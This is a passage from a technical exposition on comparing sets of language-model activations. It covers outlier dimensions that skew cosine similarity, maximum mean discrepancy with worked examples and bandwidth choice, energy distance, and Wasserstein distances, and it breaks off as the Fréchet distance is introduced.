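Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed how few coordinates can determine a cosine. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

so one can average each term over many random pairs and see which coordinates contribute most. They did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models with 768 coordinates each. They also removed the largest contributor, recomputed every cosine, and checked how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones could explain.

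| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variance explained without the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% |

Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing one of the 768 coordinates in BERT's activations almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. In GPT-2, this took removing three coordinates, which reduced the explained variance to 23%. The values of these "rogue dimensions" depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, so the cosine between two activations could largely reflect punctuation and position.

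They then set individual coordinates to zero while the models ran. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT. These results suggested that cosine similarity mostly reflected coordinates the models hardly used.

### Outliers in current models

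Those four models are small and date from around 2019. Later research distinguishes massive activations, which are enormous values at a few particular tokens, from outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme values for most inputs.

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) searched for massive activations in 24 versions of recent open models. It counted a value as massive if it was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates in the same vector. Twenty of the 24 had at least one. The peak was 17,664 in Qwen3-8B and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Peaks in the Qwen3.5 family were in the hundreds or low thousands, and three of its four models had no massive activations. Larger models usually had higher peaks than smaller ones in the same family, but the differences between families were much greater.

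Values this large almost entirely determine cosine similarity. In the Qwen3-8B vector that contained the peak, the median coordinate had a magnitude of 3.14. If the other 4,095 coordinates all had that magnitude, together they would account for about 0.01% of the vector's squared length. Two vectors with the same peak in the same coordinate would have a cosine similarity above 0.999, whatever the texts were about.

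*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values, called spikes, to one or two early blocks. The residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them. Spikes occur at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary caused a spike when placed first. In Llama 2 7B, once the spike appeared, the activations of different spike tokens had cosine similarities close to 1.

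Reading activations at the last token avoids the first-token spike, but some chat templates end in a newline, which may have a spike too, so it helps to check the largest coordinate at the chosen position. Averaging over all tokens is riskier. If one token in 50 has a coordinate of 17,664, that coordinate is still about 353 in the average. With the other coordinates again at 3.14, two such averages would have a cosine of 0.76 even if they had nothing in common but the spike. Two prompts that begin with the same token also have identical activations at that token, so the spike makes the conditions look more alike than they are.

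A study can miss spikes if it leaves out certain tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two directions held 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B it found no value above about 40, and the variance was spread over hundreds of directions. Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly every token causes a spike in Llama-3-8B when it comes first. The most likely explanation is that *Model Internal Sleuthing* didn't include first tokens.

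Spikes may also become less common as designs change. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, an extra normalisation step after each block lowered the peak from 3,818 to 520 without making the model worse at predicting text. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small models had a separate, protected channel for the answer, the spikes reappeared inside it.

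*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found between 4 and 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight models. In most of the models, these dimensions raise the probability of common words such as "the". Setting them to zero lowered next-word prediction accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-3-8B, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Only OPT-13B and Gemma-9B were almost unaffected by zeroing their outlier dimensions.

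The 2021 warning that a few coordinates can dominate a cosine therefore still applies to many current models, though how strongly they dominate depends on the model, layer and token. The claim that such coordinates hardly affect a model's behaviour has held up less well. The two studies used different models and different rules for selecting coordinates, so they don't directly contradict each other, but it is no longer safe to delete an outlier on the assumption that it hardly affects the model's behaviour.

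### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies transform the activations before computing the cosine. The table includes principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Centring on a reference mean | A large shared offset | Coordinates with a large variance still dominate, and the result depends on the reference texts |
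| Standardising each coordinate | Offsets and unequal variances | Coordinates that hold mostly noise get as much weight as the rest |
| Dropping the top principal components | The directions with the most variance | The prompt's effect may lie in those directions |
| Dropping or clipping outlier coordinates | Spikes and outlier dimensions | The model may use the values that are lost |
| Replacing each value with its rank in the vector | Dominance by a few huge values | The sizes of the values are lost |

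When we compare two centroids, the mean we subtract for centring should come from a third, varied set of prompts, with activations read at the same layer and position. If we instead subtract the mean of both conditions together, m = (ā + b̄)/2, the centroids become (ā − b̄)/2 and −(ā − b̄)/2. These are opposites, so their cosine distance is 2 however similar the prompts are. This happens to any two different vectors when we subtract their own mean, as it did to (10, 1) and (10, −1) above. Subtracting the neutral condition's mean doesn't work either, because it turns the neutral centroid into the zero vector, which has no direction.

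Dropping principal components carries a similar risk. If the researcher computes the components from both conditions together and the prompt has a large effect, the top component may be the difference between the conditions, and dropping it would remove the effect under study. Computing the components from separate reference texts reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several of these remedies by comparing cosines between words with human ratings of the words' similarity. Standardising worked best and helped in every model, except in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had exceptionally high variance. Using ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

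The share of total variance held by the single most variable coordinate can show whether dropping directions is likely to help. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, calculated this share for 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. It was above 1% in nine of them, most of which were plain language models, and reached 41% in GPT-2. In those nine, dropping the top ten principal components raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the correct similarity labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while dropping ten random directions instead changed very little. In the other ten models, dropping the top components lowered the correlation by 0.014 because they held useful information. These tests compared pairs of sentences, so they don't show how much a distance between two prompt conditions would improve.

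Centring can change cosines greatly without changing which activations are closest to each other. When Holmström and colleagues centred their activations, a nearest-neighbour score that runs from 0 to 1 changed by only 0.003 on average. The approximation given earlier suggests that this is because a long shared mean divides all the distances by about the same number, which mostly preserves their order. Centring therefore matters more for interpreting the size of a distance than for ranking activations by distance.

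The same study warns against keeping only the directions with the most variance, a common way to reduce the size of the data. In several models, two principal components held 98% of the variance at the layers where languages overlapped most. A classifier using those two components identified a text's language no better than chance, but with the remaining directions it was 96–99% accurate. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average random cosine and the number of components needed for 98% of the variance alongside any similarity score.

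In the experiment closest to a comparison of system prompts, Sun, Lu and colleagues tried to identify which of 30 characters a model was playing. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97, while a method based on the nearest neighbours by cosine reached 0.77. Centring changed the cosine method's score by less than 0.005, and dropping up to 25 components didn't improve it. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern with lower scores. The information about the character probably lay in directions with little variance, which centring and dropping components don't amplify enough.

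Projecting the activations onto ten directions learned from labelled examples raised the cosine method's score to 0.91 in Llama. This requires labels and separate data for learning the directions. The resulting distance also covers only differences related to those labels, so an auditor could miss unexpected changes.

### When to ignore length

Cosine similarity ignores the length of activation vectors, which makes sense when length differs for reasons unrelated to the question. *PDTrim* (2025) measured an average activation length of 14 at the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 620 at the last, so it used cosine similarity to compare layers. Lengths also vary between models of similar size. Sun, Lu and colleagues found averages of 23 in Mistral-7B, 40 in Llama-3.1-8B and 783 in Qwen3-8B, so raw Euclidean distances from these models would not be comparable.

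Another argument for ignoring length is that most current models normalize an activation h before passing it to a block. A step called RMSNorm replaces h with √d · h/‖h‖ (apart from a learned scale for each coordinate), where d is the width, so doubling the length of h doesn't change the next block's input. Length still matters afterwards, because the block adds its output to the original h, and the same output changes the direction of a longer activation less. For example, adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns the vector by 45 degrees, but adding it to (10, 0) turns it by only about 6.

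In some tasks, the distance that activations move is informative. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether an answer is correct from how far a model's activations move between layers and between tokens. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity made the predictions much worse, sometimes worse than chance, in Qwen3 models, which reason step by step before answering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason this way, the cosine versions were sometimes as good as the Euclidean ones or better.

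Length is also essential for steering, since the length of a difference vector shows how strong a prompt's effect is. In a comparison between two prompts, the cosine distance would miss an effect that only makes the activations longer. The ratio of the centroids' lengths would capture this effect and takes little extra computation.

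## Maximum mean discrepancy

The distance between centroids compares only the means of two sets. A more general approach is to pick any function f that turns an activation into a number, average f over each set, and subtract one average from the other. If both sets come from the same distribution, the two averages agree for every f, apart from sampling error; otherwise, they differ for at least one f. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class can produce.

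The class has to be limited. Otherwise f could equal a million at the 100 activations in A and zero everywhere else, and the difference would be huge even for two samples from the same population. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, restrict f to functions of limited size built from a kernel, or similarity function. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2h²)),

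which is 1 when x = y and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth h sets how fast it falls. The allowed functions are weighted sums of kernels centred on points z₁, z₂ and so on (and the limits of such sums):

f(t) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(zᵢ, t), with Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ 1

The condition on the weights stops f from taking very large values or changing sharply over distances much shorter than h.

The function with the largest difference turns out to be simple. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

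f*(t) = (average of k(aᵢ, t) over A) − (average of k(bⱼ, t) over B).

Gretton and colleagues call this the witness function. It is positive where A is denser and negative where B is denser. In their plot for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, it is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution is denser, and positive in between. Evaluating it at each activation shows which questions contribute most to the distance between two prompts.

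### The kernel formula and a worked example

Inserting f* into the definition gives a formula that needs only kernel values:

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Take A = {0, 1}, B = {2, 3} and h = 1. The kernel values are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
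| 2 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |

The four values within A average 0.803, and so do the four within B. The four between the sets average 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.162.

The witness function gives the same answer. Its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.730, 0.432, −0.432 and −0.730, so its averages over the two sets are 0.581 and −0.581, which differ by 1.162. To meet the size condition, we divide f* by √1.162 = 1.078. The difference then becomes 1.078, which is the MMD.

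### Biased and unbiased estimates

The calculation above includes the similarity of each vector to itself, which is always 1. This makes each set look more tightly clustered than its population, so the estimate is too high on average. Leaving out the self-similarities gives an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD between the populations. In the example, the average within each set drops to 0.607, and the estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.769.

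For a Gaussian kernel, the two estimates differ by exactly

(1 − s_A)/n + (1 − s_B)/m,

where n and m are the sizes of the sets and s_A and s_B are the average similarities between different vectors within each. With 100 activations in each set and an average similarity of 0.6, the difference is 0.008. That sounds small, but many real prompt effects are no larger.

The unbiased estimate can be negative, unlike the biased one, which is a squared length. If the populations are identical, the unbiased estimate averages zero, so it falls below zero in some samples and above it in others. A negative value means that the vectors happened to be more similar between the sets than within them. Researchers should report negative values as they are, because replacing them with zero would bias the estimate upward.

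When the same questions run under both prompts, the ordinary unbiased formula can give a nonzero value even if the prompt has no effect. For example, if A = B = {0, 1}, with bᵢ = aᵢ for every question, it gives −0.393, because it counts each question's similarity to itself in the comparison between the sets but not within them. Gretton and colleagues also give a version for sets of equal size that leaves out the terms k(aᵢ, bᵢ). This version gives exactly 0 here and stays unbiased for paired sets as long as the questions are independent of each other, so it is the better choice for paired data.

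The unbiased formula can't be used when a set contains only one vector, because it divides by n(n − 1), which is then zero. For example, *MMD-Flagger*, in its tests on hidden states from the middle layer, compares a single response, represented by one vector, with five responses sampled at each of ten temperature settings.

### The mean embedding

MMD is also a distance between centroids, but in a different space. Every kernel corresponds to a map φ that turns an activation x into a vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that φ(x)·φ(y) = k(x, y). The average of φ(x) over a distribution is its mean embedding, μ. Gretton and colleagues prove that

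MMD² = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

Expanding the square gives the three averages in the kernel formula, so nobody has to compute φ.

The kernel determines how much information about a distribution the mean embedding retains. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, two different distributions always have different mean embeddings. A polynomial kernel of degree two doesn't guarantee this, because it can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tails.

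The guarantee applies to populations and doesn't determine how many activations are needed to detect a difference. MMD with a characteristic kernel can miss a large difference in a sample of a few hundred activations.

### What the kernel decides

| Kernel | k(x, y) | What the MMD measures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·y | Distance between centroids |
| Cosine | x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | Distance between the mean unit vectors |
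| Cubic | (1 + x·y/d)³ | Differences in the mean and in second and third moments |
| Gaussian | exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2h²)) | Any difference between distributions, with a sensitivity that depends on h |

With a linear kernel, φ(x) is just x, so the mean embedding is the centroid. With a cosine kernel, φ(x) is x scaled to length 1. For A = {(1, 1), (1, −1)} and B = {(1, 0), (1, 0)}, the mean unit vectors are (0.707, 0) and (1, 0). The distance between them is 0.293, and its square is 0.086, the same value as the corrected average of cosine distances found earlier for these sets. The corrected average therefore compares the two mean unit vectors, and it can't detect a change in spread that doesn't move either one.

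A Gaussian kernel can detect a difference between populations that have the same mean. Suppose one population consists of the values −1 and 1 in equal proportions, and another consists of −3 and 3 in equal proportions. Both have a mean of 0, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of 0. The Gaussian kernel with h = 1 gives average similarities of 0.568 within the first population, 0.5 within the second and 0.068 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.932.

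Another advantage of the Gaussian kernel for activations is that it depends only on x − y, so the large shared offset that compresses cosine distances does not affect it. Coordinates with very large variance still dominate the kernel's value, because they dominate the Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖.

If activations are first scaled to unit length, ‖x − y‖² equals twice the cosine distance, and the Gaussian kernel becomes exp(−(cosine distance)/h²). The MMD then ignores length but still responds to the spread of directions. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this combination to identify which of 115 language models had written a set of responses. It converted each response to a unit vector with a separate text encoder and measured the MMD between models for each question. The nearest reference was the right model 81.3% of the time with a Gaussian kernel and 80.4% with a linear one, so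 nearly all the useful information in that task was in the averages. Finer features of each distribution would have been hard to estimate from only four responses per question.

*Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) suggests adding a small multiple of a Gaussian kernel to a linear one. The sum is characteristic but still gives most weight to differences in the mean.

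### Bandwidth

The bandwidth determines which distances count as near. The table shows its effect on A = {0, 1} and B = {2, 3}.

| h | Similarity at distance 1 | Biased MMD² | Unbiased MMD² | h² × biased MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1.162 | 0.769 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 3.93 |

When h is too small, every vector is similar only to itself. For any two sets of sizes n and m without repeated vectors, the biased estimate then becomes 1/n + 1/m and the unbiased estimate becomes 0, regardless of how different the sets are.

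When h is too large, every pair has a similarity near 1 and the MMD shrinks towards 0. The squared MMD approaches ‖ā − b̄‖²/h², so it mostly reflects the difference between the means. The last column approaches 4, the squared distance between the two means. The contribution from differences in spread shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/h⁴, so a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one.

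A fixed bandwidth also limits how large the distance can get. If B moves from {2, 3} to {10, 11}, the biased squared MMD at h = 1 rises from 1.162 to 1.607, but moving B to {100, 101} doesn't increase the MMD further. Once every vector in A is far from every vector in B, the kernel values between the sets are close to zero, so additional movement barely changes the result. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) contrasts this with transport distances, which follow such translations exactly. A Gaussian MMD close to its upper limit shows that two prompts produce separate clusters, but not how far apart the clusters are.

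### The median heuristic

Most researchers set h to the median distance between all pairs of vectors in the two sets combined. Gretton and colleagues used this rule as a compromise between the two extremes. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) describes the rule as the standard in empirical work, although most of the theory doesn't support it. In *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017), Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa could not establish where the rule came from.

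The median heuristic sets the bandwidth h from H, the median squared distance, but some authors use h = √H and others use h = √(H/2). For the sets {0, 1} and {2, 3}, H is 2.5, the two bandwidths are 1.58 and 1.12, and the biased squared MMDs are 0.877 and 1.120. A reader who wants to reproduce a value therefore needs to know which formula was used.

The rule helps when comparing layers or models, because multiplying all activations by ten also multiplies h by ten and leaves the MMD unchanged. It also works well when the prompt mainly shifts the mean. Garreau and colleagues found that for large shifts in the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, the median was almost identical to the bandwidth that maximised a measure of the test's power (its probability of detecting a real difference). For high-dimensional data, *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (2014)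 reports that the exact bandwidth hardly affects the power to detect a shift in the mean, provided that h is at least of the order of √d. Smaller bandwidths perform badly. The median usually meets this condition, because its square is about twice the total variance of the activations, as *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) found the median competitive with the best of five fixed bandwidths in three simulated scenarios.

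For other kinds of difference, the median is often too wide, as Garreau and colleagues found for changes in variance. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) simulated two pairs of distributions with the same gap between their means, but the distributions in one pair were narrower and so overlapped less. The test had to detect from 150 samples that this pair was further apart.

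| Bandwidth as a multiple of the median | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 79% | 90% | 77% | 33% | 4% |

The limit above predicts the collapse at wide bandwidths. A wide kernel mainly measures the gap between the means, which was the same in both pairs.

These simulations used data with one or two dimensions. The closest evidence for vectors like activations comes from Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*. They took embeddings of music, audio and images with 128 to 2,048 dimensions, drew two separate samples of 780 vectors, and altered one sample in a known way. They either shifted every vector by the same amount, shrank the sample by 10% towards its centroid, or rotated it about its centroid. Rotation changes the directions in which the sample varies but not its mean or total variance.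 They chose the strengths so that the rotation changed the distribution at least as much as the shift did, as measured by optimal transport.

| Change | Gaussian, median h | Gaussian, h about 0.22 × median | Cubic kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | Detected in every run | Detected in every run | Detected in every run |
| Contraction | Detected in every run | Detected in every run on images; not run on music and audio | At most 6 of 20 runs |
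| Rotation | At most 4 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 on music and audio, 26 of 50 on images | At most 3 of 20 runs |

Only a narrow range of bandwidths was useful. At a tenth of the median, the Gaussian kernel missed most of the shifts in the mean. More data also helped. On image embeddings, the median bandwidth detected the rotation in every run with 10,000 vectors per set. The cubic kernel's squared MMD contains an explicit term for differences in second moments, but this term was too small relative to the sampling noise for the kernel to detect contraction.

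In fifteen comparisons between collections of music, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the squared MMD at the median bandwidth was 0.64 to 0.67 times ‖ā − b̄‖²/h². This is roughly the expected ratio, because in many dimensions most distances within a set are close to the median. Most similarities are therefore close to exp(−1/2) = 0.61, and a small shift of the mean changes the squared MMD by about 0.61 × ‖ā − b̄‖²/h². For small prompt effects, MMD with the median bandwidth may therefore add little to the distance between centroids. If a prompt regroups the questions without moving their average, as happened in part of the change that Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured, a study with a few hundred questions could easily miss it.

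Computing the median from both sets together causes another problem, because the bandwidth then depends on the difference being measured. Suppose two sets of 100 activations lie very far apart compared with the spread within each. Of the 19,900 pairs, 10,000 connect the two sets. This is just over half, so h is about the distance between the sets, and the squared MMD is about 2 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.79, however large that distance is. If one set has 130 activations and the other still has 100, most pairs lie within a set. The bandwidth then falls to about the spread within the sets, and the squared MMD rises to about 1.2 or more, although neither population has changed.

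Computing the bandwidth h once from separate data avoids this. Hu and colleagues computed it from calibration questions that they didn't use in the comparison. A study of prompts could compute h at each layer from the activations under the neutral prompt, then use that value for every comparison at that layer. The distances from the neutral prompt to the deceptive, openly wrong and irrelevant prompts would then use the same scale.

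### Several bandwidths and learned kernels

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) adds together Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths instead of choosing one. The squared MMD under the summed kernel is the sum of the squared MMDs under each kernel, so narrow kernels can contribute differences that wide ones miss. This adds little computation because the slow step is computing the distances between vectors, which all the kernels share. But the sum also includes noise from uninformative bandwidths. Reporting the MMD separately at, say, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reference bandwidth shows more about the kind of difference than the sum does.

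MMDAgg tests whether two sets differ at all, but it doesn't replace a measure of the distance between them. It runs tests with many kernels and bandwidths, and concludes that the sets differ if any one of the tests passes a specially chosen cut-off (*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, 2023). It doesn't need to set data aside to choose the kernel. In experiments by Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, it detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs in every embedding space, but took about 16 times as long to compute as a single kernel. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) still uses MMDAgg and a related method, MMD-FUSE, as baselines for new tests.

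A kernel can also be learned from data. A good criterion for choosing it is the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, because maximising this ratio approximately maximises the test's power. Maximising the MMD alone ignores how much the estimate varies between samples, as *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) points out. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) use this ratio to train a neural network that produces the kernel. A Gaussian kernel applies the same bandwidth everywhere, while a learned kernel can be sensitive to small differences in one region and ignore large ones in another.

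The data used to learn the kernel can't be reused for the test, since a flexible kernel can find differences between any two samples. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to split both sets, fit the kernel on one part and run the test on the other. With paired activations, both versions of a question should go into the same part. Splitting 100 questions leaves very few for either step, so learned kernels suit larger studies. They are also a poor choice for comparing effect sizes, because if each model or layer has its own learned kernel, the MMDs are on different scales.

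### Energy distance

Energy distance replaces similarities with ordinary distances and has no bandwidth:

E(A, B) = 2 × (average distance between A and B) − (average distance within A) − (average distance within B)

The average distance between {0, 1} and {2, 3} is 2, and the average distance within each set is 0.5 (counting each vector's distance to itself), so the energy distance is 2 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. For the populations {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, which have the same mean, it is 2 × 3 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the energy distance also detects differences in spread.

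Statisticians developed energy distance separately from MMD. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that it is exactly twice the squared MMD under the kernel

k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖).

This kernel is characteristic for distributions whose average distance from the origin is finite. It is unbounded, unlike a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth. Moving B to {10, 11} raises the energy distance from 3 to 19, and moving it to {100, 101} raises it to 199. Energy distance is therefore useful for measuring large effects. But it grows in proportion to the norm of the activations, so it must be divided by a typical distance between activations in the neutral condition before models can be compared.

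Energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, but it does fix an exponent. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that ‖x − y‖ can be replaced by ‖x − y‖^q for any q above 0 and up to 2. At q = 2, the result is twice the squared distance between centroids. Smaller exponents, like a smaller h, make the measure more sensitive to fine detail. In their simulations, ordinary energy distance (q = 1) and a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth detected a shift in the mean about equally well. The Gaussian kernel was much better at detecting a change in variance, although its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew. When the distributions differed by a rapid ripple in their density, exponents of 1/3 or less gave almost no errors, while q = 1 and the Gaussian kernel did much worse.

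### Computing cost

The full estimate compares every vector with every other, so doubling the number of activations quadruples the computation. For 400 activations per prompt with 4,096 coordinates each, there are about 320,000 pairs and 1.3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. Testing the result against chance by randomly relabelling the activations adds little computation, because it reuses the same kernel values. The estimate becomes slow with many tokens per response, since 100 tokens from each of 400 responses per prompt give 3.2 billion pairs.

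Gretton and colleagues give a cheaper estimate that uses each vector only once. It takes the questions two at a time and computes

k(a₁, a₂) + k(b₁, b₂) − k(a₁, b₂) − k(a₂, b₁)

for the first two, the same for the next two, and so on, then averages the results. This is unbiased and needs almost no memory, but it varies much more from sample to sample. They recommend the full estimate when data are scarce and the cheap one when data are plentiful and computing time is the limit. Block estimates lie in between, applying the full formula within small groups of vectors and averaging over the groups. The martingale version in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* has an approximately standard normal distribution when the populations are identical, so it doesn't need random relabelling.

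Another option is to approximate the table of kernel values with one of low rank r, which reduces the work from about n² to about n × r. Gretton and colleagues cautioned that its effect on the test's threshold was unknown. For a typical comparison of prompts, with one activation from each of a few hundred questions, none of these shortcuts is worth the loss of precision.

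## Other distances between sets: transport, Gaussian and classifier-based

MMD with a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, but its value depends on a bandwidth and stops growing once the sets are far apart. Several other measures need no bandwidth, and some keep growing as the sets move further apart. Most of their weaknesses come from having far more dimensions than activations.

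One small example shows how they differ. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and each prompt condition produces four equally likely activations:

- A: (13, 1), (13, −1), (7, 1), (7, −1)
- B: (11, 3), (11, −3), (9, 3), (9, −3)

Sets A and B both have the mean (10, 0). The variances of the two coordinates are 9 and 1 in A, but 1 and 9 in B. A covariance matrix has these variances on its diagonal, and its other entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. Here those entries are all zero.

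| Measure | A to B |
|---|---|
| Euclidean or cosine distance between centroids | 0 |
| MMD with a linear kernel | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance between centroids | 0 |
| AUROC of a linear classifier | 0.5 (chance) |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel with h² = 20 (the median squared distance) | 0.099 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 1.38 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2.83 |
| Fréchet distance | 8 |
| AUROC of a classifier that can use squared coordinates | 1 |

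The first four measures miss the difference completely. The sizes of the other values can't be compared because the measures have different units.

### Wasserstein distance

Imagine each activation in A as a small heap of earth, and B as the places where the earth has to go. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to move it. For two sets of n activations, it is

W(A, B) = minimum over all matchings π of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖,

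where π assigns each activation in A to a different one in B. In the example, the cheapest plan moves (13, 1) to (11, 3) and treats the other three corners in the same way. Each move has length √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. A common variant, W₂, averages the squared lengths and takes the square root, which also gives 2.83 here.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, give a second definition of the Wasserstein distance W that resembles the definition of MMD. W is the largest difference between the averages of f over the two sets, where f can be any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. W is a metric, detects any difference between distributions, and is in the same units as the activations.

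The main weakness of the transport distance is the number of samples it needs. Weed and Bach explain that when a distribution fills all d dimensions, the distance between a sample of size n and its own population shrinks only as n^(−1/d). Halving that distance therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, which is about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. They also prove that the rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower than the layer's width.

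In the earlier example, two identical populations have 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, and we sample 100 activations from each. Any two activations are about 90 apart, so even the best matching gives a W of about 89, although the true distance between the populations is 0. If a prompt moved the second population by 20 units, W would rise only to about 91. The distance between centroids would show the change much more clearly, rising from about 9 to about 22.

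Pairing removes most of this noise. Matching each aᵢ with its own bᵢ is one of the allowed plans, so W can't exceed the average of ‖bᵢ − aᵢ‖. If the prompt's effect is small compared with the distances between questions, that plan usually gives the smallest average distance, and W equals it. For paired sets, the Wasserstein distance is therefore often just this average, which is simpler to calculate directly. The Wasserstein distance is more useful for unpaired sets with few dimensions, when the size of a large separation matters. Energy distance also keeps growing with separation and is easier to estimate.

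### Sliced Wasserstein distance

In one dimension, the cheapest plan is easy to find. One sorts both sets and matches the smallest value with the smallest, the second with the second, and so on. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this shortcut by projecting the activations onto many random directions θ of length 1 and averaging the results:

SW(A, B) = average over θ of W(θ·A, θ·B)

Projecting the example onto its first coordinate gives 7, 7, 13, 13 for one set and 9, 9, 11, 11 for the other, which are 2 apart on average. Projecting onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives the same four values for both sets, so the distance is 0. The average over all directions is 1.38, but an estimate from only a few directions could be anywhere between 0 and 2.

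The sliced distance is still zero only when the distributions are identical, and it needs far fewer samples. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019) shows that the error can shrink as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. The sliced distance is also faster to compute, because sorting takes much less time than searching for the best matching. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, distorted known distributions by increasing amounts and recorded the smallest distortion that each test detected. On simulated data with up to 100 dimensions and on particle-physics data, the sliced distance was about as sensitive as MMD with a polynomial kernel and the Fréchet distance, and it required much less computation.

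In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures on average about 1/80 of the length of any one shift, so a small sliced distance may still reflect a large movement. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) describes a stronger version, the max-sliced distance, which uses the direction with the largest difference instead of averaging over directions. But when there are fewer activations than dimensions, some direction separates almost any two samples, which inflates the maximum. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) gives error bounds for the max-sliced distance that depend on the data's effective dimension instead of its full number of dimensions.

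The averaged version suits large unpaired collections, such as the activations at every token of thousands of responses, where computing a full MMD would be slow.

### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance uses only the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

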